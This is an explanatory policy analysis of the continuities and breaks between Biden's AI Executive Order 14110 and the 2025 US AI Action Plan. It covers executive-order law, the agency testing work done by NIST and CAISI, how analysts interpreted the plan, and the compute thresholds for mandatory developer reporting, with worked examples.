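# Continuity and Rupture between Biden-Era AI Policy and the 2025 US AI Action Plan

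## Executive Order 14110, its revocation and the July 2025 plan

The Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. The plan lists steps federal agencies could take to promote the American AI industry, speed up the building of data centres and power supply, and strengthen the country's position against China. It succeeded a very different document, Executive Order 14110, a long set of instructions on the safe development and use of AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

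Biden gave "the highest urgency" to governing AI safely, while Trump set out to secure "global AI dominance". Yet under both presidents, the Commerce Department has had a leading role in developing ways to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, for dangerous abilities. Analysts disagree about whether the 2025 plan broke with Biden's policy or kept much of its administrative structure under other names. The answer depends partly on what Biden's order and the plan could each legally do.

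The Commerce Department is the cabinet department responsible for trade, industry and export controls. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develops measurement methods and technical standards but has no power to regulate companies.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president, mostly to executive branch officials. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. In *Executive Orders*, a report for the Congressional Research Service (Congress's research staff), Richards (2021) treats the power as inherent in the presidency, with a legal effect that varies from order to order. An order has the force of law if it rests on appropriate authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders* (2014). That authority comes from the Constitution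 or from a statute delegating power to the president.

A president can direct the Secretary of Commerce to write a guideline as head of the executive branch, but needs a statute to make a private company hand over information. Biden therefore required reports from AI developers under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence.

Even inside the government, an executive order has limited power. Biden's definition of "agency" excluded independent regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress made partly independent of the White House. His order "encourages" these regulators to act, whereas it says that cabinet secretaries "shall" do so. Orders also depend on money that Congress has appropriated, and both Biden and Trump wrote that condition into their AI orders.

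A later president can generally revoke or modify any earlier order, according to the summary of Richards's report on the legal-research site beSpacific. This requires no vote in Congress. Wilhelm, an analyst at the same research service, quotes a counsellor to President George W. Bush who in 2008 described an order on budget earmarks as one that "future presidents have to repeal or live with". Congress can also nullify an order that rests on power it delegated.

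### The main parts of Executive Order 14110

Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), runs to 36 pages. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 specific actions that the order assigned to over 50 federal entities. A typical clause names an official, a deliverable and a deadline, such as requiring the Secretary of Commerce to establish guidelines within 270 days. The order stood for nearly fifteen months, so most of its deadlines had passed by the time it was revoked.

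Reporting by developers was the part that bore most directly on companies. Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defines this as a model trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gives three examples of such tasks:

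- helping non-experts to make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically
- evading human control through deception

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses. Companies had to report their training activities, who possessed the finished model's weights (its learned parameters), how they protected those weights, and the results of safety tests. An interim threshold based on computing power determined which models were covered. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

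The testing provisions rely on red-teaming, which the order defines as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, most often by a dedicated team using an adversary's methods. NIST had 270 days to write guidelines that would let developers carry out such tests. It also had to extend its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published earlier in 2023, to cover generative AI. In addition, it had to start work on benchmarks for "evaluating and auditing AI capabilities", especially harmful ones in cybersecurity and biosecurity. The Department of Energy had to develop tools to assess whether a model's outputs could amount to nuclear, chemical or biological threats. Biden ordered a separate national security memorandum for military and intelligence uses.

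The order's biosecurity provisions responded to the worry that AI would make it easier to design a dangerous pathogen and then buy its genetic material from a commercial supplier. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had to write a framework for screening such purchases, and agencies that fund life-science research had to require grant recipients to buy from compliant suppliers. Biden also told the Secretary of Defense to contract with the National Academies, which advise the government on science, for a study of how AI raises or lowers biological risk.

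The civil rights provisions mostly concerned ordinary automated decisions about people rather than frontier models. The Attorney General had a year to report on AI in sentencing, parole, policing and prisons. The Department of Labor also had a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on discrimination in AI-assisted hiring, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development had 180 days to address tenant-screening software.

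Another large part of the order dealt with federal agencies' own use of AI. It required the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, to issue guidance under which each agency would appoint a Chief AI Officer and follow minimum safeguards wherever AI affected people's rights or safety. The order also supported adoption by discouraging agencies from imposing blanket bans on generative AI and telling them to give staff secure access to it for experiments and routine tasks.

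### Revocation, and what it left standing

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 through Executive Order 14148, a bulk repeal that the Federal Register (2025) printed on 28 January. It rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, a later order of the same kind. The AI order is item (ggg) on the list, between an order on Covid-19 vaccination of federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. In the repeal's statement of purpose, Trump attacks diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation but does not mention AI.

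The revocation ended the president's instructions, so officials no longer had a duty under the order to finish late reports or repeat annual ones. The White House AI Council lost its legal basis because Biden had established it in the order. The presidential direction behind compulsory reporting also ended.

Revoking an order does not by itself undo the work agencies have completed under it. Once an agency has issued a document or signed a contract, that act has its own legal basis, usually in the agency's statutory powers. Biden's order and both of Trump's contain the same standard clause saying that nothing in them impairs authority that the law grants to a department or its head. Trump's lawyers evidently understood that completed actions would survive revocation, since Executive Order 14148 also directs two White House officials to review the actions agencies had taken under the revoked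 orders and to "rescind, replace, or amend" them as appropriate. National security memoranda went through a separate procedure, in which the national security adviser had 45 days to recommend which of them to rescind.

Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. Its opening section mentions revoking AI policies, but the later sections revoke nothing and refer to Executive Order 14110 as already revoked. According to the text in the Federal Register (2025), Trump told his advisers on science, AI and national security to submit an action plan within 180 days. They were also to review everything done under Biden's order, and agency heads were to suspend, revise or rescind whatever stood in the way of AI dominance. If an agency could not finish a repeal at once, officials were to grant every available exemption in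 the meantime. A formal regulation, for instance, generally stays in force until the agency completes the legal steps for withdrawing it. Trump also gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise two memoranda on agencies' use and purchase of AI.

Several kinds of product could therefore outlive the order that prompted them:

- **Finished guidance.** NIST's publications stayed valid as NIST's publications. The risk framework was older than Biden's order anyway, and the 2025 plan recommends that NIST revise it, which presupposes that it still exists.
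- **Signed agreements.** A contract such as the one for the National Academies study binds its parties on its own terms until it expires or one of them lawfully ends it.
- **Staff posts.** Agencies appointed Chief AI Officers under the budget office's guidance, so the posts depended on that guidance and on what replaced it. The 2025 plan goes as far as recommending a formal role for the officers' council.
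- **Bodies with another legal basis.** No clause of Executive Order 14110 created the US AI Safety Institute, the testing body that the Commerce Department set up within NIST after the order. Revocation left it in place, and in June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

This kind of survival gives little protection, because an agency head who can issue guidance can usually withdraw it and serves at the president's pleasure. After revoking an order, a new administration still has to decide what to do with each document, contract, post and office left behind. Executive Order 14179 began that process. The Action Plan is the best public record of what the administration wanted from what remained six months later.

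### The Action Plan of July 2025

The administration asked for public comments before writing the plan and received more than 10,000, according to *Trump's Plan for AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Three officials signed the plan's introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser.

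The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has three pillars. "Accelerate AI Innovation" is the longest, with fifteen subsections on topics ranging from deregulation and open models to worker training and government use of AI. "Build American AI Infrastructure" covers permits, the electricity grid, chip factories and cybersecurity. "Lead in International AI Diplomacy and Security" covers exports to allies, controls on chips, and biosecurity. Good Morning America's *Trump administration's new artificial intelligence plan focuses on deregulation, beating China* (2025) reported that the plan includes over 90 federal actions.

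The introduction to the White House's July 2025 plan refers to Biden's "dangerous actions", and the opening subsection says Executive Order 14110 "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". "Foreshadowed" is a fair word, because apart from the reporting duties, most of the order consisted of guidance, studies and instructions to officials, and the heavier regulation that its critics feared had not yet been imposed.

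The dispute over continuity is largely about two passages later in the plan. One, in the innovation pillar, is headed "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem". An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do or how reliably it does it. The White House calls rigorous evaluations "a critical tool in defining and measuring AI reliability and performance" in regulated industries, and suggests that regulators explore using them when applying existing law. NIST and CAISI would publish guidelines so that agencies could test AI systems for their own purposes. CAISI would convene agencies and researchers at least twice a year to compare methods. The Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation would fund testbeds, which are secure settings where researchers can try out AI systems.

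In the other passage, in the diplomacy and security pillar, the White House warns that the most powerful AI systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near ...", and names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It reasons that, because American companies lead the field, the dangers in their models are probably a preview of what adversaries will soon have. The main recommendation is to evaluate frontier systems "for national security risks in partnership with frontier AI developers". CAISI would run the evaluations, with help from agencies that have the relevant expertise. It would also examine foreign models for backdoors and other malicious behaviour. Federal agencies, including CAISI, would recruit leading AI researchers.

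These passages support both the case for continuity with Biden's order and the case for rupture. NIST and its parent department remain central, and weapons and cyberattacks are still the dangers to test for. The plan's list of security risks omits evasion of human control, the remaining example in Biden's definition. In the innovation pillar, however, the White House raises a related concern, conceding that the inner workings of frontier systems "are poorly understood" and proposing a research programme on interpreting and controlling them. The larger difference is in the obligations on companies. The plan does not restore compulsory reporting, and it uses the Defense Production Act only as a source of investment in manufacturing technology. A developer could refuse to let CAISI examine a model without breaking any rule.

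The plan does not bind the agencies either. Its proposals appear under the heading "Recommended Policy Actions", and its introduction gives the objective as "to articulate policy recommendations". *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (Rubin, Damle and colleagues, 2025), a briefing from the law firm Latham & Watkins, says the plan "is not a formally binding document", and a client alert from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"* (2025), refers to "nonbinding policy goals". Even items that begin with words like "Mandate" or "Require" have no legal effect until an agency with the necessary power acts on them. That wording can easily mislead readers, as can AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, which lists the plan as "enacted" on the day of its release. The recommendations also have no completion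 dates, whereas Biden's order had many.

On the day the plan was published, Trump signed three executive orders that put some of its recommendations into effect: one to speed up permits for data centres, one to promote exports of American AI technology, and one against ideological bias in AI models the government buys. None of them dealt with testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. For that, the plan relied on CAISI's and NIST's existing powers and on voluntary cooperation from developers.

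## How analysts compared the two policies

In the weeks after the White House published the Action Plan, think tanks, law firms, trade groups and journalists compared it with Biden's policy and reached opposite conclusions. NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, called the difference between the two administrations "effectively night and day". *Assessing the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, published in the online law and security policy journal Just Security, found "notable continuity with several key Biden-era priorities".

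Much of this disagreement comes from what each writer chose to compare. Some looked at the aims the two presidents announced, some at the legal duties each policy placed on companies, and others at the work each policy gave federal agencies. By July 2025 the aims and duties had changed a great deal, but much of the agencies' work had not.

### Announced aims

In a statement released the same day as the plan, Patrick Hedger, policy director of the association NetChoice, accused the Biden administration of trying to "command and control" the AI industry. He praised Trump for asking where government could help companies and otherwise staying out of their way. As evidence, he cited the plan's promises to cut red tape, expand energy production and revisit the Federal Trade Commission's investigations. The statement does not discuss how either administration tested models.

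Other supporters of deregulation saw the same contrast. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the plan "a breath of fresh air" compared with Biden's order. *AFP Applauds White House Directive on AI*, a statement from the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, says the plan "course-corrects" four years of attempts to centrally control AI development. The group had earlier urged the administration to work with Congress to put its policies into law, because companies needed certainty about the future.

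The law firm Bracewell drew a similar conclusion in more measured language. It contrasted Executive Order 14110's aim of making AI "safe and secure" with Executive Order 14179's aim of removing policies that hold back innovation, and so described Biden's strategy as regulatory and Trump's as deregulatory. Bracewell quoted a passage from Biden's order about testing AI systems for risks before people use them, but did not compare it with the plan's own passages on testing.

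In *On AI security risks, US plan shows overlap between Trump, Biden*, a comment piece for the regulatory news service MLex, Whitford (2025) found "a certain continuity" between the plan and Biden's policy, particularly in studying and testing advanced models. Trump had presented the plan as a departure from the "crazy rules" of a "woke" predecessor, but he had political reasons to exaggerate the contrast, and announced aims are weak evidence of what agencies will do.

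Dean Ball, the plan's main drafter, called it "a replacement for the Biden executive order" in Statecraft's interview *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, then added that it was more of a report than an order. Ball gave the interview a few weeks after leaving his post as a senior policy adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. His description partly supports both sides, since the plan replaced the order as the main statement of federal AI policy but did not take the same legal form.

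### Legal duties

*Winning the Race*, a National Law Review article by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs (28 July 2025), calls the plan a "significant shift". The firm contrasts Biden's oversight of advanced models, under powers such as the Defense Production Act, with the plan's policy of deregulation, construction and competition. But it says some national-security and model-evaluation work "remain[s] active", particularly through CAISI.

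Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) took a stronger version of this view, describing "a sharp reversal" in AI governance, industrial policy and national security. The measures Rostoum listed as dropped were worldwide limits on access to computing power, safeguards in government purchasing, civil rights audits and transparency requirements. Rostoum also acknowledged that the plan proposes new work on making AI systems secure by design, led by the Department of Defense together with NIST and other agencies.

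Analysts who compared the duties each policy placed on companies relied on a difference that is easy to verify, since the plan does not include Biden's reporting duty. But this comparison covers only a small part of Biden's order. Most of its hundred-odd actions were instructions to officials, who could continue similar work under Trump without new obligations on companies.

### The work of federal agencies

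Just Security found continuity in the two administrations' goals. Both wanted to help American AI companies grow, expand government use of AI, and reform permitting so that developers could build the computing and energy supply they needed. The article also noted that the 2025 plan "shies away from the word 'safety'" but still has CAISI evaluate models for weapons and cyber risks. The new elements it identified were the plan's optimistic tone, its campaign against ideological bias in models the government buys, and its attempt to steer federal money away from states with burdensome AI laws.

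In a collection of comments for the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, Graham Brookie saw "more continuity than it may appear" from Trump's first term through Biden's to the plan, especially in investment, chip manufacturing and competition with foreign adversaries. Brookie saw the main divergence in "governance and guardrails". In the same collection, Trey Herr thought the Trump administration had in effect rebranded two of Biden's programmes, one that subsidised chip factories and one that tried to get companies to build security into their software.

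*Inside Trump's Ambitious AI Action Plan* (2025), published by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI the day after the plan, gave the most balanced of these early readings. Its five authors saw a clear shift from coordinated safeguards to market-led growth, but also continuity in the government's ability to evaluate models, researchers' access to computing power, and the use of AI in science. In their view, the plan moves away from prescriptive regulation but still uses technical standards and model evaluations to manage risk.

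In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Bullock (2025) listed federal evaluation of frontier models first and welcomed the plan's warning that the most powerful systems might soon pose new national-security risks. Bullock also wrote that the plan's value would depend on the orders and agency actions that followed it, a caveat that applies to every comparison based on the text alone.

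### Chips and industrial policy

Analysts disagreed more directly about industrial policy, meaning government efforts to build up a chosen industry. CEPA described Trump's policy as a reversal. The Diplomat's *In Some Ways, Trump’s New AI Action Plan Actually Looks Familiar* (2025) concluded that the plan continued Biden's policy in most important respects. Its examples were support for data centres, export controls on advanced chips, and the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that gives academics and start-ups access to computing power. The Diplomat credited Executive Order 14110 with promoting data centres on federal land, but that policy came from another Biden order, signed in January 2025.

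Both articles discuss the administration's decision, a week before the plan came out, to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China. CEPA presents the decision as proof that Trump preferred out-exporting China to restricting it. The Diplomat describes it as a flexible exception to a policy that still limited sales of the most advanced chips, citing the plan's proposals for stricter enforcement and for chips that can verify their own location.

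The Diplomat and CEPA differed partly because The Diplomat gave more weight to the plan's text and CEPA to the administration's actions. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) also considered what the administration had done. Its annotated edition of the plan cites Trump's cancellation of Biden's worldwide framework for chip exports and the large AI deals with Gulf states, and calls the new approach "markedly different". Just Security noted a tension between the plan and the administration's actions without trying to resolve it. The plan called for denying adversaries advanced computing power, but the administration had just approved the H20 sale and had done little to tighten controls on chipmaking equipment. Readers in July 2025 had good reason to give the actions more weight, because the plan did not bind anyone to its enforcement recommendations.

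### Harms left out and agencies short of staff

Analysts disagreed less about the civil rights parts of Biden's policy. *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) collects short comments from scholars affiliated with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In it, Nicol Turner Lee found a "stark contrast" over bias. Biden's order aimed to reduce discrimination by AI systems, while the plan proposed removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal guidance. Stanford HAI likewise found no clear commitment in the plan to protect the public from fraud, discrimination, privacy violations or child sexual exploitation.

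The Action Plan reduced protections without always reducing the government's role. In the Brookings collection, Sorelle Friedler objected to the rule that AI bought by federal agencies should reflect "objective" truth. Friedler found it "remarkably heavy-handed" in a document largely devoted to removing regulation, because it would involve the government in private companies' decisions about what their models may output.

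Some supporters agreed with the critics that the administration worried less about AI risks, but they approved of this. In *Experts React* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), James Lewis praised the plan because it did not "obsess" over risks that Lewis thought were often imaginary. Bullock had praised it for taking risks from frontier models seriously. Both could find support in the plan, which has an optimistic opening and a specific warning about weapons and cyberattacks. The other CSIS contributors wrote mainly about carrying out the plan and said little about Biden's policy.

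Several analysts doubted that agencies could do the work the plan assigned them. Stanford HAI counted 103 policy actions, about a third of which name no lead agency, and found no timelines and no clarity about new funding. At Brookings, Stephanie Pell welcomed the proposed evaluations of frontier models but questioned whether agencies could recruit and keep the necessary experts after the administration's mass dismissals. Raj Korpan wrote that the National Science Foundation, to which the plan gives several research tasks, had abruptly cancelled more than 1,600 active grants. At the Atlantic Council, Herr pointed out that the State Department had just closed the office responsible for countering China in technical standards bodies, which the plan treats as a priority.

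*The New U.S. AI Action Plan's Missed Opportunity*, from the National Taxpayers Union, objects to the reversal itself. The group, which advocates lower taxes and spending, welcomed a more market-oriented policy and was not defending Biden's order. It described efforts to address frontier-model risks and biosecurity as bipartisan, but judged much of the remaining strategy "a clear departure" that gave less priority to recent work on risk and safety. It argued that successive governments in other G7 countries had generally kept some continuity in AI regulation, while American policy was becoming more likely to change with each president. On this view, an abrupt reversal does harm even when the new policy is better, because companies and agencies cannot count on it lasting.

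### Whether a numerical score can settle the matter

Scoring both policies with the same method could avoid these differences of emphasis. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for scoring AI policies and applies it to 91 documents, most of them American. The results do not support a numerical comparison between Executive Order 14110 and the Action Plan.

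The method works in four steps:

1. Software cuts each document into passages of 200 words, with an overlap of 50 words.
2. A language model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for 31 definitions of policy features, such as "Testing & Evaluation Requirements".
3. The software measures how closely each passage matches each definition, using cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two vectors. For each definition it keeps only the document's best-matching passage.
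4. It combines these best matches into weighted averages for five broad subjects: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy.

The 91 documents do not include Executive Order 14110 and include the Action Plan only as separate sections, so neither policy has an overall score. The section on evaluating frontier models for national-security risks scores 53.6 for national security and 46.2 for safety and security. The section on building an evaluations ecosystem scores highest for industrial policy, at 53.1.

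Carvão and colleagues warn against reading their scores as measures of strictness. The scores measure whether a subject is present in the text. They do not measure legal force or distinguish a provision that restricts something from one that promotes it or grants an exemption. This limits comparisons between the plan and Biden's other policies in the collection. For export controls, Biden's worldwide chip framework, which Trump had cancelled, scores 62.2 and the plan's section on enforcing chip controls scores 66.9, but the higher score does not show that Trump's policy is stricter.

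The tool also has trouble separating related subjects. A bill to protect AI whistleblowers scores 52.8 for testing requirements, slightly above the 50.8 for the plan's section on evaluating frontier models. The tool also favors long documents, because it keeps only the best match and a longer text has more passages that might score well. Executive Order 14110, at 36 pages, would have an advantage over any single section of the plan. Carvão and colleagues have published their code, so a researcher could add Biden's order, but its score would not show which duties survived.

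### Five questions that separate the disagreements

A more useful comparison takes one task at a time and asks five questions about it:

- **Is the task still done?** An agency may drop a task that remains in an official document, or continue one whose original order has gone.
- **Who does it?** A new name may hide the same staff and powers, while an old name may survive after the experts have left.
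- **What legal force does it have?** Companies may have to take part, or they may be free to refuse.
- **Which harms does it cover?** A government can keep testing for weapons risks while giving up its work on discrimination.
- **Who pays for it, and who sees the results?** A task without money may exist only on paper, and outsiders cannot judge secret results.

The plan's recommendation to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks shows how the answers can point in different directions.

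The government still evaluates AI models. Fortune (2026) reported in May that CAISI said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. CAISI had also just announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The number of evaluations gives little indication of how thorough each one was.

The US AI Safety Institute still tests AI systems under its new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but its remit has changed. According to a briefing paper by the House Science Committee (2026) for a January hearing on the plan, Howard Lutnick, Trump's Commerce Secretary, made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for AI testing. He also told it to conduct unclassified evaluations of security risks and to evaluate systems from the United States and its adversaries.

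The policies differ most in legal force, because the plan did not restore the reporting duty Biden had imposed on developers. The Diplomat describes the loss as a "requirement for red-teaming and reporting", which slightly overstates what Biden had done. His order never made a model's release depend on passing a government test, and developers let federal testers examine their models by agreement under both presidents. The change was that developers no longer had to supply information alongside that voluntary testing.

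The plan kept Biden's concern with weapons and cyberattacks but left evasion of human control off its list of security risks. Biden's order had assigned discrimination in hiring or housing to other agencies, so it was never part of this security work. Turner Lee's finding of a stark contrast over bias is therefore compatible with Whitford's finding of continuity in testing.

Funding and public access to test results remained uncertain in July 2025. The plan assigned work to CAISI but no budget, which only Congress could provide. Just Security argued that CAISI would need both adequate resources and a statutory basis to carry out its national-security tasks. Biden's reporting requirement would have sent test results to the government rather than the public, and the plan set no general rule for publishing what CAISI found in American models. Outsiders would therefore have had difficulty judging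 the quality of the tests under either policy.

### The strongest case for continuity

Six months after Trump ordered a review in Executive Order 14179 to find AI policies to abolish, the administration had kept the body that tests frontier models and proposed more work for it. According to Stanford HAI, the Commerce Department, especially NIST and CAISI, received some of the most extensive mandates in the plan. This suggests that a government opposed to most of Biden's AI policy still found frontier testing useful. The National Taxpayers Union's description of frontier-model risks as a bipartisan concern supports this conclusion.

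Those who see a rupture can answer that keeping such an office was easy once it was no longer backed by compulsory reporting. The plan was advisory, testing was voluntary, and the administration was cutting the federal workforce from which the testers would have to come. A May 2026 Fortune article gives this answer some support, presenting the administration as taking up oversight policies it had "once rejected", including a possible government-industry group on evaluating models before release. If the White House had to change course in 2026, its commitment in 2025 was weaker than claims of continuity suggested.

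This reply is good on legal force and political commitment but less convincing on whether the work continued, because CAISI's evaluations and agreements show that the office remained active. The continuity argument also needs a narrow scope, since evidence that one testing body continued does not show that the rest of an order with more than a hundred actions did.

### The strongest case for rupture

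The opposing argument begins with the people and companies the policy affected. The plan has no equivalent of Biden's reporting duty for developers, his civil rights programme or his deadlines for officials. On this view, calling the plan continuity because CAISI still tests models would give one office more weight than all those obligations and protections.

The reply is that much of Biden's policy was never binding, so losing the binding rules changed less than the rhetoric suggested. The best evidence comes from a critic of Biden. In *Comment for the Record*, written for NetChoice in October 2025, Hedger repeated the "night and day" comparison but complained that "a handful of Biden-era policies remain". Hedger named the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Biden White House in 2023, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and a set of Labor Department principles on AI and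 workers, which the department had taken off its website but not formally withdrawn.

Hedger worried that states might copy even "dormant and unenforced" policies, or that a later president might revive them. The comment cites Colorado's AI law, which offered a legal defence to organisations that followed NIST's framework. A president could tell NIST to rewrite the framework, but could not repeal the Colorado law by executive order. Hedger also listed guidelines for red-teaming, benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities and the Energy Department's testbeds among the parts of Biden's order that deserved review and perhaps formal withdrawal. The same comment praises the Action Plan, which recommends more work of all three kinds.

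That is a serious problem for the claim that the two policies were completely different, but it does not restore the civil rights programme. A document that no agency enforces does little to help someone whom a hiring system has unfairly rejected, and Hedger was complaining about policies that might return, many of which had already stopped working. The Diplomat and Stanford HAI both found continuity elsewhere, but they also counted the weaker protection of the public as a real change.

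## Compulsory reporting by developers of large models

The reporting duty in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 was the order's only binding requirement for frontier developers. It operated for just under a year, through a mandatory survey. The Commerce Department had not finished a permanent rule when Trump revoked the order.

### What companies had to report

Biden gave the department 90 days to start collecting information on training, model weights and safety tests. According to the Federal Register text, the reports on training had to cover future plans and protections against "sophisticated threats", and developers had to describe what they had done in response to test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power, even if they trained no models on it.

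The clause on red-teaming was narrower than it sounds. Until NIST wrote its testing guidance, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four subjects:

- whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to obtain biological weapons
- whether it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities
- whether it could use software to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could copy or spread itself

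The clause did not require companies to run these tests, so a developer that had not tested for a danger had no result to report.

A separate clause required the department to propose rules under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models. Biden based that clause on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

### The thresholds and how to check a model against them

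Biden left the department to decide which models and clusters were large enough to report, and set interim thresholds until it did:

| What the threshold covers | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
| Computing clusters | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, from machines in one data centre linked at over 100 gigabits per second |

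An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as an addition or multiplication. The thresholds for models are the total number of operations used in training, while the threshold for clusters is a number of operations per second.

A developer can estimate the total before training starts, using a common rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a model learns from. For each token, the computer does roughly two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, to produce a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

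Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

That is 36% of the general threshold, so the developer would not have had to report it. The same model would have reached the threshold if trained on about 42 trillion tokens. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is just over the threshold.

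The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the one for general models. Training a model with 20 billion parameters on one trillion tokens of genetic sequence takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which would have required reporting, although a general model trained with the same amount of compute would have been far below its threshold.

The order's reporting threshold for computing clusters is consistent with its general threshold for models. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs use only part of a cluster's theoretical speed. At 40%, the run would take about 29 days, so the order covered clusters that could train a reportable model in roughly a month.

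### From a survey to a quarterly rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls and surveys defence-related industries, was responsible for collecting the reports. On 26 January 2024, two days before Biden's deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* that the department had collected initial responses from major AI developers and computing providers. The Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing such responses unless the president decides that withholding them would harm national defence, so outsiders cannot judge how complete or useful the responses were.

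In September 2024 the bureau proposed to replace the survey with regular reports. Under the draft in the Federal Register (2024), companies would have had to come forward themselves instead of waiting for the bureau to find them. The process had four steps:

1. Every quarter, a company would email the bureau about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including any it planned for the next six months.
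2. The bureau would send back detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.
3. The company would have 14 days to complete an unfinished answer and seven days to clarify one.
4. A company with nothing further to report would confirm this each quarter for seven quarters, after which it could stop.

The bureau kept the general threshold of 10^26 operations but counted fine-tuning (further training that shapes a model's behaviour) as well as initial training. It moved biological models to a separate survey. For clusters, it raised the networking speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that all machines be in one data centre, so linked machines at several sites could have counted as one cluster.

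Under the draft, the bureau would ask about the subjects in Biden's order and also for "other information" about a model's safety and reliability or about risks to national security. The draft cited section 4.2 of the order for this last item, but the order does not contain it.

The reporting requirement would have affected few companies. The bureau estimated that between zero and fifteen exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced technology companies. It estimated the total reporting burden at 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were fifteen.

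### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Critics questioned whether a law about defence production could support a reporting system for AI safety. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, pointed out that Biden's order addressed broad "societal harms" such as algorithmic discrimination, yet based its authority for section 4.2 on a Cold War law on national defence.

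The Defense Production Act lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when necessary to administer the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support national defence. Even if this allows the government to ask a factory how many missile parts it can make, it might not allow the government to ask whether a commercial AI model can copy itself.

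The bureau answered this objection in its proposal by arguing that makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and security software were already using AI, so the government needed to know who was building the most capable models and whether it should support their development. It added that unreliable or easily hacked models could cause accidents or fail in military use. Adversaries might also use such models to develop weapons, and the government would need to know about dangerous capabilities to prepare. The Act's definition of national defence helps this argument because it includes homeland security.

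The bureau also had an established practice of surveying industries. The law firm briefing *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (Skadden, 2024) says that the bureau has authority under the Act to survey industries and that the proposal would add "ongoing periodic reporting" to its existing survey rules. The legal question was how far that authority extended. Counting developers and clusters is close to an ordinary study of industrial capacity. The case is weaker for collecting every large developer's safety results each quarter indefinitely, because similar reasoning would cover almost any hazardous civilian technology.

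The bureau said it would use the reports to determine which models were secure enough for products essential to national defence. *Every Quarter on the Quarter* (2024), a post on the legal blog Inside Government Contracts, warned that this rationale "could have serious implications for government contractors".

A company would most naturally have challenged the final rule in court, but the bureau had not issued one when Trump revoked the order.

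### Computing power as a measure of danger

Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticised the thresholds for using computing power to decide who must report. Computing power measures how much work went into a model, but the government is concerned with what the model can do. A large model may be harmless, while a smaller one may be dangerous because its developer used better methods or specialised data. As methods improve, later developers can also reach the same ability with less computing power.

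Biden's order partly recognised this by setting a much lower threshold for biological models. Its definition of a dual-use foundation model also refers to dangerous abilities. In the bureau's draft, however, only computing power triggered the duty to notify, so a developer would not have had to report a dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations.

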